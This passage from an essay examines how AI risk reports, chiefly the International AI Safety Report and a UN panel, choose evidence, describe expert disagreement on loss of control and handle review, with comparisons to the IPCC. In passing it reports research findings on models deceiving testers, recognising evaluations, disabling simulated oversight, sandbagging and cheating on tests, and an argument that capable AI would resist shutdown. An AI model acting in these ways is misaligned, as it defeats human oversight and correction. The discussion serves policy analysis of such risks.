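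The third mark is the best protection against this, but the author chooses which objections to discuss. When no one has published a strong objection, an author can meet it by answering the weak ones. It also excludes many sceptics, because a newspaper column that dismisses the risk in a few paragraphs rarely considers the reply. The mark would work better if someone from the other side judged whether the author had answered the right objections.

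The introduction to the 2026 edition has no such list. In it, Bengio and colleagues say they used a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025. They cite several system cards, in which companies describe their tests of a new model. System cards often fall short on the second and third marks, but few outsiders can test a model before its release, so excluding the cards would leave out information that is hard to get elsewhere.

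### How the IPCC treats unpublished material

Under the IPCC's procedures, authors are to give priority to peer-reviewed literature, but they may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutions. They must check the quality of such material and supply a copy of anything not publicly available so that reviewers can ask to see it. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information under the procedures, and blogs and social media are not allowed.

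The IPCC learned the need for these checks from an embarrassing mistake. It wrote in its 2007 report that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, taking the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article about one scientist's speculation. WWF had repeated a claim that suited its cause, and the IPCC had failed to check the date. The IPCC expressed regret in 2010 and tightened its procedures the following year.

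The UN Panel's reference list would not meet the IPCC's rules. It includes Reuters news stories and a blog post by the chief executive of Google. Some of these are harmless, such as the Reuters story cited for the claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which hardly needs a journal source. A more serious problem is that the list contains the 2026 International AI Safety Report as two separate entries. The Panel cites it for the evidence dilemma and for the finding that governance instruments are fragmented, so on these points it repeats the report without confirming it. The first of Bengio's six marks would discourage this, since a synthesis is not an original contribution.

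A cut-off date also limits what evidence counts, but the chair can make exceptions. After writing for the 2025 edition had finished, OpenAI announced o3, a model with much better scores on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a chair's update, in which he treated the scores as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew o3's real-world effects. Footnotes to several key findings refer readers to the update. It was useful, and later progress supported it. But such exceptions depend on the chair's view of which late news matters, and a chair who is worried about AI may be quicker to notice worrying news.

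### What a stricter rule would remove

Many arguments about AI risk, and many replies to them, appear only in preprints (papers posted online before peer review), institutional reports and forum posts. The 2026 edition's section on loss of control cites 64 references for the first time, 26 of them (41%) as preprints.

Admitting only peer-reviewed work would remove evidence from both sides. It would exclude a 2025 preprint reporting that language models can often detect when they are being tested, which is one of the more worrying findings. It would also exclude *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), one of the best sceptical papers on the subject. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and saw human traits that were not there.

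The rule would have had less effect on the general dispute over extinction. The 2026 team cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible. Four of the first group and three of the second appeared in journals, so the rule would have changed the ratio from 6:4 to 4:3.

None of the 64 references is a forum post. This excludes many of the fullest arguments for the risk, along with Barnett's reasons for optimism and Trammell's account of why sceptics leave the debate. But admitting forum posts freely would probably make the imbalance worse, because the forums where people discuss these questions at greatest length attract people who already take the danger seriously. A better rule would admit a post if the writers citing it could explain what it adds and had looked equally hard for a reply.

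### Counting company sources

The 2026 edition marks a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published the work or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. This makes one kind of sponsorship easy to count, but the asterisk does not mark every paper that company staff helped to write.

The section on loss of control cites 81 different works, and 14 of them (17%) have an asterisk. The section on labour markets cites 54, and 3 of them (6%) have one. The share of company work is therefore about three times as high in the section on loss of control. These numbers are small, and three more asterisks in the labour-market section would raise its share to 11%.

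Some company papers also seem to be missing an asterisk. A 2025 paper on whether automated researchers could subtly underperform has none, although Anthropic published it on its own website. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic's researchers on the inner workings of language models, has none either. Adding these two would bring the share for loss of control to 16 of 81, or 20%. The 2026 team took its examples of a model suspecting a test from a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which also has no asterisk.

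The most likely reason for the difference is access. Economists can study jobs with national surveys and data from freelance websites, while researchers who want to know how the newest models behave often depend on the companies that build them. Most of the marked works on loss of control are system cards or studies of how models behave in tests, so companies supplied much of the laboratory evidence. But none of the ten works the team cites for or against the plausibility of extinction, the most disputed judgement, has an asterisk.

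Readers can't infer which way a source leans from company authorship. Several of these company papers report that the firm's own models cheated on tests or behaved deceptively, which a company would usually prefer to hide, though a cynic might say such findings make its products seem powerful. The asterisk also doesn't mark philanthropic funding, so someone who worries that charities have paid for the alarming arguments would have to trace the grants separately.

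### Rebuttals that nobody has written

Rules for choosing evidence cannot make up for papers that were never written. In the odds example, a careful reader moved from 50% to 92% because the counter-arguments were missing, and a better choice of sources from the same literature would not have brought them back to 50%.

The four works cited for the view that extinction is implausible show how thin this literature is. They support a sentence about whether AI will ever have the necessary capabilities and whether monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour. One analyses the rhetoric of AI hype, and another is an article in a medical ethics journal. The third is a survey of scepticism co-written by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is himself convinced that nobody will be able to control advanced AI. The fourth, *Examining Popular Arguments against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and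 colleagues, 2026), reconstructs three sceptical arguments because scholars had given scepticism little rigorous treatment. Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the 2026 report, co-wrote the paper.

So none of the four is a sceptic's own technical case. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) was a stronger candidate. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on the 2026 report, argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy and that people can keep control of it with fairly ordinary safeguards. The essay was published through an institute at Columbia University rather than in a journal, but the report cites many other works that had not appeared in journals. It was therefore probably left out of this sentence through an oversight or a judgement about relevance, not because of a rule.

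A synthesis can at least tell readers that a rebuttal is missing. In the interim report, Bengio promised to identify gaps in the literature in the hope of spurring research. The passage on evidence gaps in the 2026 section on loss of control lists detailed threat modelling (working out how a harm could come about), estimates of uncertainty, and thresholds for when a model becomes too dangerous. It does not mention a shortage of sceptical arguments. Better estimates of uncertainty could lower the apparent risk as easily as raise it, but threat modelling mostly means working out more ways for things to go wrong. If funders used this list to choose projects, the literature might be even more lopsided by the next edition.

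The organisers of the 2026 edition had time to commission the missing work. Planning ran from February to July 2025, and the writers used evidence published before December. A sceptic who started in February would have had about nine months to write a full case and publish it somewhere the writers could cite. The team could have asked a believer to reply in that time, so that the new paper also had to withstand criticism.

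## Putting expert disagreement into words

Report writers have to describe a dispute in a few sentences, and many officials will read only those. A word such as "some" or "plausible" can make an argument seem stronger or weaker without making any statement false. The International AI Safety Report covered loss of control in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so readers can see how the wording changed.

### Three editions

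In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio called the likelihood of loss of control "highly contentious". He explained that researchers' disagreements about future risks of this kind often came from different expectations about what steps society would take to limit the risks, how well those steps would work, and how quickly AI would advance.

Officials need to know the reasons behind an expert's estimate. An expert may think the risk is small only because he expects governments to act, and if officials took his estimate as a reason to do nothing, it would no longer apply.

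The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described three camps of experts. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the outcome could be so severe. The passage has no references, so a reader can't find out who belongs to each camp or how large it is. Computer Weekly quoted the sentence, so its readers learned that opinion was split three ways but not how evenly.

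The rest of the 2025 section is more useful because it gives arguments together with their weaknesses. For example, it explains a mathematical argument that capable AI systems would tend to resist control. Most goals are harder to achieve when an overseer can interfere, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to evade the overseer. Even a machine whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The section then points out that some of the key mathematical models wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. The models also rely on the idea of an AI system's "goals", which nobody can observe directly in today's general-purpose AI.

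The 2025 report also tied its forecast to the pace of AI progress. It judged that AI was unlikely to develop the capabilities for loss of control within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out. Officials can use this forecast because the pace of progress is something people can watch.

In the foreword to the October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) wrote that AI systems could now work autonomously for longer, which made them harder to oversee. By February 2026, the report therefore had more experiments to cover, but it covered the dispute itself more briefly.

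In their list of key points, Bengio and colleagues reduced the three camps to two. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention, given how severe it could be. The list has no separate group for experts who simply think it likely. An expert who puts the risk at 50% and one who puts it at 1% could both say it merits attention, although they would probably recommend very different policies.

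The main text of the 2026 section instead divides experts by whether they think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Someone who expects AI systems to escape control but do limited damage fits neither side. The 2025 report allowed for this view by noting that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

After describing the two sides, Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can be sure how likely loss of control is, but that it could be extremely severe. The 2026 team has thus adopted as its own summary a position close to that of the middle camp in the 2025 edition. That position may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the fact that experts disagree, and someone who thinks extinction implausible would not accept it.

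The 2026 report also cut some of the more reassuring evidence on misalignment, an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. The 2025 report had called the evidence mixed. It said that more capable systems exploit mistakes in human feedback more often, but that feedback had also greatly reduced some kinds of bad behaviour and that AI could help people give better feedback. The 2026 section keeps only the finding about exploitation. But the 2026 report also dropped the mathematical argument for worrying, and it states clearly what AI systems could not yet do, such as reliably copy themselves to new computers or stay on track through long tasks.

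### Behind the six references and the four

Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it is not, which looks like a fair summary of a divided field. None of the six is an experiment. Five are the 2024 warning in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and others, a classification of large-scale risks that Stuart Russell co-wrote, and three academic articles on extinction or human disempowerment. The sixth is a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examines nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate, and concludes that it would be extremely hard for AI to cause extinction by these means but that the possibility could not be ruled out.

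The chair of the 2026 report, one of its senior advisers (Russell) and one of its informal reviewers (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh) wrote or co-wrote three of the six between them. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the six slightly weaker as outside support for the report's judgement.

The four works cited for the other side have a bigger problem, because at least two of them dispute the view they are meant to support. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) classifies sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved" and tries to rebut them. An earlier survey, also titled *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), ends by suggesting ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. An official who follows the reference for the sceptics' case will find an opponent's reply to it.

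Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey does include some good sceptical points. One is that AI systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail in disastrous ones, so engineers will have a chance to learn. They reasonably reply that nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how a future system might fail. Another is that an AI catastrophe requires a long chain of conditions and won't happen if any one of them fails. They call this incorrect because AI is already harmful, but harm from today's systems does not make every one of those conditions more probable.

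The other work that argues against the sceptics has better manners. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the preprint of the article that the 2026 team cites, reconstruct three arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews:

- The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. They find this largely unsupported, since attention to current harms has held steady or grown.
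- The Argument from Human Frailty is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human recklessness and error. On this view, reducing those would make special research on an AI takeover largely unnecessary. They reply that people may need such research to learn which human failings matter most.
- The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans in almost every domain. They could refuse to build it, deny it weapons or switch it off.

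Only the argument about checkpoints bears directly on whether extinction is plausible. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would help once a superintelligence exists, because such a system could probably manipulate people and acquire resources without their help. A sceptic could answer that this is true by definition, and that defining a superintelligence does not show that anyone can build one.

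None of the three arguments supports the claim that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, which is half of what the 2026 team attributes to the sceptics. Swoboda and colleagues also name a rare example of rigorous academic criticism, a 2022 paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, which is not among the four references. The article should not be mistaken for advocacy of the sceptics' position, since one co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development.

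If these two works moved to the other side, the count would be eight to two instead of six to four. That would not make extinction more plausible, because the number of publications is weak evidence of an argument's strength. But officials could then see that the writers had found hardly any academic work by sceptics.

The sceptics do quite well in the passage itself, where they get 28 words and two reasons, compared with 13 words and no reasons for the people who think extinction plausible. But the rest of the section is organised around the worried side's case. It describes deception, models that recognise tests, and models that disabled simulated oversight, all of which counters the claim that monitoring will catch the problem, and it includes no reply from the sceptics. The section cites even *Lessons from a Chimp* only to support the need for more rigorous methods, and the 2026 team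 does not mention the paper's complaint about anecdotes.

### Capabilities, propensity and deployment

The three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control (capabilities, harmful propensity and deployment) improve on the 2025 edition. That edition listed only the first two as main factors and mentioned deployment as something that affected how capable a system would need to be.

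This structure can show two people where they disagree. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of sufficient capabilities in the next ten years at 10%. If those capabilities arrive, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the systems have a harmful propensity and, if they do, a 25% chance that they are deployed with enough access to cause harm. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. A worried colleague who says 80%, 50% and 75% arrives at 30%, which is 60 times her figure. His estimate is eight times hers on capabilities, 2.5 times on propensity and three times on deployment. They differ most on capabilities, so they should discuss that first.

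Each chance has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. A system that can deceive its testers is more likely to be given wide access, so multiplying three separate estimates would probably give too low a figure.

Deployment is the condition that governments can affect most directly. Bengio and colleagues divide it into how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has more ways to copy itself than a customer service chatbot does. This division comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a November 2025 preprint whose first author, Charlotte Stix, is one of the report's 33 writers. The scheme is sensible, but critics had almost no time to respond to it before the writers stopped collecting evidence.

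The structure also shows that the account of the sceptics leaves out propensity. The claim that AI will never have the capabilities denies the first condition, and the claim that monitoring will work is mainly about safeguards in deployment. Yet two of the best-known sceptics have argued about propensity. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Mitchell told the newspaper El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". LeCun's claim that engineers can keep later systems within limits is also about propensity. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, so he does not claim that AI will never have the capabilities.

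### The UN Panel's consensus

The UN Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 lists loss of control among the prominent risks and refers to possible "catastrophic outcomes". These statements are also covered by the report's "broad consensus" disclaimer, under which members need not endorse every point.

The Panel is supposed to document disagreement, and a general disclaimer does this poorly because it applies equally to every sentence. Suppose that the report contained 100 findings and that the 40 members endorsed an average of 95 each, leaving 200 individual doubts. Two members could doubt each finding, or half the Panel could reject the same ten, including the one on loss of control. The disclaimer would be true in both cases, so officials could not use it to tell them apart.

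This kind of disclaimer lets people from 37 countries sign one document quickly, and it protects members who would face trouble at home for dissenting by name. But the International AI Safety Report's description of two camps, though badly sourced, at least shows readers that loss of control is one of the disputed subjects.

### The IPCC's fixed words

The IPCC asks its authors to use calibrated language, meaning fixed words for degrees of likelihood and confidence. Its guidance defines the likelihood terms as follows.

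| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose, so authors can choose the narrowest term their evidence supports. They rate confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree, so they can report "limited evidence, low agreement" without giving a probability.

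Fixed terms let readers see which way expert opinion on a scientific question has moved over time, and roughly how far. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007, and by 2013 it said human influence was extremely likely to be the main cause. In 2021 the IPCC said it was unequivocal that human influence had warmed the planet.

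The IPCC's terms for probability are less clear to readers who don't have the table in front of them. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which members of the public interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The researchers recommended printing the numbers next to the words.

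Bengio and colleagues do not use such a scale for loss of control, and have good reasons not to assign it a likelihood. The IPCC usually assigns one only when its confidence is high, after long series of measurements and many runs of climate models. Loss of control, in the report's sense, has no track record. The 2026 team writes that there is not enough evidence to determine how today's capabilities and propensities would scale up to it, and lists "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps.

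A single number could also mislead. If half the experts said 0.1% and the other half said 40%, journalists would report the average of about 20%, which none of the experts believes.

These reasons do not rule out numbers altogether. According to Bengio's foreword, the 2026 team used research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific forecasts of how AI might develop. The team could have asked its own experts for their probabilities of loss of control and published the full range of their answers. It could also have used the IPCC's confidence scale immediately, since "limited evidence, low agreement" describes this question quite accurately.

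### Whether "experts disagree" helps anyone

One complaint about the phrase is that it gives a policymaker no information to act on. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law firm Covington & Burling's blog Inside Privacy, says that experts' views on loss of control "vary widely", without giving either side's reasons in that sentence. Information Age's *Experts warn of AI dangers in major new report*, on the 2025 edition, quotes a line stating that some experts thought severe risks were decades away and others did not. Neither summary is wrong, but "some" could mean 5% of experts or 60%, and an official would act differently in each case.

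Officials who read that experts disagree still learn that they cannot treat either reassurance or alarm as settled science, which is useful when a lobbyist claims otherwise. They would learn more if the writers said how many experts hold each view, why they hold it, and what evidence would change their minds. The interim report partly did this by explaining why researchers differ, as did the 2025 edition with its conditional forecast. The 2026 section has only a shorter version of the explanation.

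The 2026 team cites a survey with numbers it could have used. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of the people contacted replied, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. Even so, "between a third and a half of the researchers surveyed" would have been much more informative to officials than "some".

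The opposite complaint, which comes from both sides, is that the phrase makes a fringe view respectable. Some critics of the worried camp think that talk of extinction is science fiction and doesn't belong in a government report, while some in the worried camp think that the sceptics have no serious arguments left and are included only out of politeness. If either group were right, the wording would be a case of false balance.

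The survey gives some reason to doubt both versions, because neither side looks like a fringe among those who replied, though a view's popularity doesn't show whether it is right. The 2026 team also cites Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk?* (2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic concepts of AI safety. Some of them may be unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, which would favour the worried side. But Trammell's filter would produce the same pattern even if the arguments were bad, since people who find a subject unconvincing early on don't stay to learn its vocabulary.

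A better test for including a view is whether it comes with reasons that other experts can examine. Otherwise almost any disaster could be included if it were severe enough. Suppose an official gives the worried camp a 10% chance of being right, and that camp puts the risk of extinction at 10%. She should then act on a risk of about 1%, which is intolerably high for the death of everyone. The same arithmetic works for any imagined catastrophe to which she assigns those two figures, so she needs good grounds for them. The 2026 section gives grounds for the worried side, including experiments with real models. It gives much weaker grounds for the sceptics, so readers may conclude that the sceptics hold the fringe view.

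### Convergence

In the interim report, Bengio and his co-writers called the project essential for "moving closer towards consensus". The three editions record some agreement. The 2025 writers said experts agreed that existing systems posed no meaningful risk of active loss of control. The 2026 team also saw no immediate risk, though AI agents' behaviour that summer made this harder to say without qualification.

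The editions record no convergence on the likelihood of future loss of control. They described it as "highly contentious" in 2024 and "particularly contested" in 2025, and in 2026 opinion still varied "greatly". The number of camps fell from three to two because the writers merged two of them, and they give no evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

In October 2024, when The Wall Street Journal asked LeCun about the idea that AI would soon threaten humanity, he called it "complete B.S." The same year, Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative." Narayanan and Kapoor published their case for ordinary safeguards in 2025, while Kapoor was working on Bengio's report. These critics are few, but they are prominent and make different arguments, so it would be hard to dismiss them as a single stubborn faction.

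If Bengio wanted to claim that experts were converging, he could measure it. Before each edition, the secretariat could ask the same group of experts, including declared sceptics, for their probability of loss of control by a fixed date, and publish every answer without names. If the spread narrowed from one edition to the next, officials would have a good reason to believe the claim. They would also see whether the sceptics had changed their estimates or stopped answering.

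## Outside review and government approval

Organisers usually send drafts to outsiders before publication, so sceptics who were not invited to write a report may still get a chance to change it. The case for public reports relies on this review working. Whether it works depends on who sees the draft, who decides what to do with their comments, and whether anyone else can check that decision.

### How the IPCC reviews a report

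The IPCC has the most elaborate procedure of the three bodies.

1. The authors send a first draft to expert reviewers. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as one.
2. They revise it and send a second draft, with an early version of the summary for policymakers, to experts and governments.
3. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.
4. Government delegates then meet the authors and agree the summary sentence by sentence. They accept the much longer report behind it as a whole, without editing it.

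Review editors, who do not write the chapter, check that its authors have considered the comments. Once a report is out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments. Bommasani adds that the IPCC settles disputes by reasoned agreement, not by voting.

Even this procedure can let an obvious mistake through. Reviewers of the 2007 report questioned the passage on Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, but the authors left it in. Because the IPCC had kept the comments and replies, outsiders could later see that the authors were at fault, not the reviewers.

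The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to examine the whole process. In 2010 the Council advised review editors to make sure that authors addressed the most important comments and reflected genuine controversies. It also advised authors to document that they had considered the full range of scientific views. This advice comes close to a rule against one-sided summaries, although an author can consider a view and still dismiss it in one line.

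### How the AI Safety Report handles comments

Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts of the 2026 edition to subject specialists, who probably make up most of the 71 "informal reviewers" thanked by name. A consolidated draft then went to the 32-seat Expert Advisory Panel, the 24 senior advisers, 18 companies and 30 civil-society organisations. Including the informal reviewers, that makes about 175 people and organisations.

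The organisers chose nearly all of the outside reviewers, and the panel nominated the rest. Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that the project had no way to receive views from the public, and it has not since added anything like the IPCC's open registration for reviewers. Critics can write to the secretariat, but it is not required to reply.

The UK government's 2024 procedures, written for the first report, give panel members more rights than other reviewers. The panel should meet at least twice while a report is being prepared. The secretariat collates the members' comments and coordinates the edits, and the chair decides if the members cannot agree. The members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

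The procedures do not give senior advisers, companies or civil-society organisations the right to record dissent. If Meta or the Mozilla Foundation objected to every page of the section on loss of control, a reader would see only its name in the acknowledgements. Britain's page on the *International AI Safety Report* still described the panel's right to record dissent in July 2025, but the 2026 edition's table of contents has no section for differing views. The panel members may all have been satisfied, or some may have had objections but decided that a footnote was not worth the effort.

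Bengio and colleagues also state that the panel provided "technical feedback only". This wording mainly protects the members, who can help without committing their governments to anything, but it could also narrow what they feel free to raise. A nominee can easily present a wrong date as a technical point, but would find it harder to do so with a complaint that the whole report is too gloomy or leaves out the best argument against one of its conclusions.

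Ciarán Seoighe, who held Ireland's seat for the 2025 edition, described himself as a conduit to the country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025). If other members do the same, the panel reaches many specialists beyond its 32 seats, though readers cannot find out who those specialists were or what they wrote.

Neither the procedures nor the 2026 report provides for publishing review comments and replies, and the organisers do not seem to have published any. This makes it hard to tell whether review ever changed the balance of the text. For example, at least two of the four works cited for the sceptics' view of extinction argue against that view. A reviewer who opened the references would have noticed, so either none of the 175 reviewers did, or someone complained and the writers left the references unchanged. Published comments would show which happened.

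### Reviewers who work with the writers

Five of the 30 civil-society reviewers also employ one of the report's writers:

| Reviewing organisation | Writer it employs | Role |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Malcolm Murray | Chapter lead |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Sam Manning | Writing group |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Richard Moulange | Writing group |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Scott Singer | Writing group |
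| Alan Turing Institute | Vasilios Mavroudis | Writing group |

Carnegie also employs Jane Munga, one of the senior advisers, so it has people in three of the report's roles.

The informal reviewers add to the overlap. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, Jaime Sevilla runs Epoch AI, Ben Garfinkel runs the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Siméon Campos founded SaferAI. Each commented on a report that one of his own staff had helped to write.

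This is less improper than it may sound, because the field is small and the people who know most about testing AI models for deception tend to work in the same few places. An organisation may also have asked a colleague with no part in the report to write its comments, and a writer's boss may be a harsh critic. But such reviewers mostly share the writers' assumptions and often their funders. They are well placed to catch a misreported experiment, but not to notice that the report leaves out an argument nobody in their circle makes.

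Some of the other reviewers have reasons to object to an alarming report. The Ada Lovelace Institute mostly works on harms that AI causes now, Hugging Face depends commercially on open models, and NASSCOM, which is listed under civil society, is the trade association of India's technology industry. On loss of control, though, the most prominent reviewers lean towards concern. The informal reviewers include Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 warning about extinction, but neither LeCun nor Mitchell.

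### The UN Panel's four months

The UN Panel first met on 3 March 2026. Guterres told its members that they would set up their working methods, choose priorities, form working groups and deliver a substantive assessment "in the span of a few months" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They published on 1 July, just under four months later.

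Little of that time can have gone to review. The United Nations report cites data dated 28 May, so the members were still adding material less than five weeks before the launch, and the editors and translators needed part of those weeks. The members do not seem to have sent a full draft to outside reviewers. They list "structured consultations" with the scientific community among their next steps.

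A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published a substantial outside critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They object that the panel's members stress frontier AI and catastrophic risk while covering harm from existing systems less thoroughly. They also argue that the members call current rules inadequate without building on laws already in force, such as the European Union's AI Act, and that they rely heavily on evidence from AI developers after warning against developers' own safety assessments.

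Review exists to collect objections like these, and some look answerable. For instance, a member could dispute that catastrophe dominates the Panel's report, because loss of control has no section of its own. If the critics had sent the same points in May, the members could have changed the text or explained why not.

Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback, and to state how many members must agree before it calls something a consensus. They are not hostile to the project, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. The next report is due in May 2027, which leaves time for a public draft.

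They also find it unclear whether governments can filter the text. The UN has ruled out approving the findings. But the Panel's members promise to take account of what governments discuss at the Global Dialogue and to accept new tasks from member states, so governments will have some influence over which questions the Panel takes up.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel's preliminary report |
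|---|---|---|---|
| Who comments on drafts | Any expert who registers, and member governments | Reviewers whom organisers invite, and government nominees | Apparently nobody outside the Panel |
| Who decides what to change | The authors, with review editors checking | The writers and the chair | The members |
| Public file of comments and replies | Yes | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| Recording dissent | Governments, on request | Advisory panel members | One general disclaimer |
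| Government approval | Each sentence of the summary | None | None |

### What approval does to a text

Katharine Mach and colleagues found in a 2016 article in *Science Advances* that government review and approval generally made IPCC summaries longer. This suggests that delegates ask for explanations and qualifications more often than for deletions, although people who distrust the IPCC often imagine them crossing out inconvenient science. The added length doesn't show whether the summaries became clearer or vaguer.

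Governments sometimes delete material from a summary before approving it. The best-known case was in April 2014, when delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on reducing emissions. They could not agree on figures that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. Some developing countries feared that negotiators would use the groupings to demand more from them. The delegates removed the figures from the summary, but the figures stayed in the longer report.

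Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that the delegates had removed about three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject. He said they would accept only sentences that made no government uncomfortable.

The dispute in Berlin was about who was responsible for emissions, and the facts were not much in doubt. An AI report would probably draw its strongest objections over similar questions. The UN Panel's members write that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Delegates from either country might object more to that sentence than to one about AI escaping human control, which does not implicate any particular country.

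Requiring every government to agree can also turn a slight bias into a large one. Suppose that each of the IPCC's 195 member governments has a 1% chance of objecting to a reassuring sentence and a 2% chance of objecting to an alarming one. If they object independently, the reassuring sentence passes unchanged 14% of the time (0.99^195) and the alarming one only 2% of the time (0.98^195). A difference of one percentage point in each government's chance of objecting would make the reassuring sentence about seven times as likely to pass unchanged.

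Real delegations object in blocs, an objection usually leads to new wording, and the authors can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters. The true effect must therefore be much smaller than in this example, but it would be in the same direction. If governments disliked reassuring sentences slightly more than alarming ones, the filter would favour the alarming ones.

### Whether consensus makes reports too mild

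Several climate researchers think that the IPCC has leaned towards reassurance. In "The Limits of Consensus", published in *Science* in 2007, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the search for agreement draws attention away from extreme but possible outcomes. Their main example was sea level, which the IPCC had just projected to rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because nobody could model it with confidence. A planner who read only the range could mistake 59 centimetres for the maximum possible rise.

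In 2013, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues called scientists' tendency to understate their findings "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed it to scientists' values, since researchers who want colleagues to see them as restrained and objective will hesitate to make a dramatic claim even when the evidence supports it. On this account, the understatement begins before any government sees the draft.

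Florian Jehn and colleagues reported in 2021 that the climate literature covers warming of 3°C or above too little, given how likely it is. A year later they found that successive IPCC reports had focused increasingly on lower temperatures.

There are good replies to all three. The IPCC stated openly what its sea-level range left out. Governments had agreed in Paris in 2015 to aim for well below 2°C and then asked the IPCC about 1.5°C, so attention went to what they had asked about. A list of past underestimates is weak evidence unless someone has searched as hard for overestimates. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters have argued that many studies of climate impacts rely on a scenario with implausibly high emissions. If they are right, the same literature can be too mild about some things and too alarming about others.

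A habit of caution would be a poor remedy for a literature accused of exaggerating the danger of AI, as the earlier example of ten arguments shows. Two literatures that looked almost alike gave estimates of 92% and 96%, when the right answers were 50% and 96%. Suppose that caution halves the weight of the evidence in both cases (it halves the logarithm of the odds). The estimates fall to 77% and 84%, so the first is closer to the right answer and the second is further from it. An official still can't tell which situation she is in, because nobody has found the missing arguments.

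Caution also means different things in different professions. For a scientist it means not announcing an effect that may not exist, and for a safety engineer it means not overlooking a possible danger. Many reviewers of the AI Safety Report work for organisations founded to prevent disasters, so they may well think it cautious to keep a frightening sentence in. Government delegates who wanted investment would tend to push for milder wording. Whether a report ended up too mild would depend on which group made the final decisions. In Bengio's project the writers do, and they mostly come from the same professional world as the reviewers.

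### The American refusal

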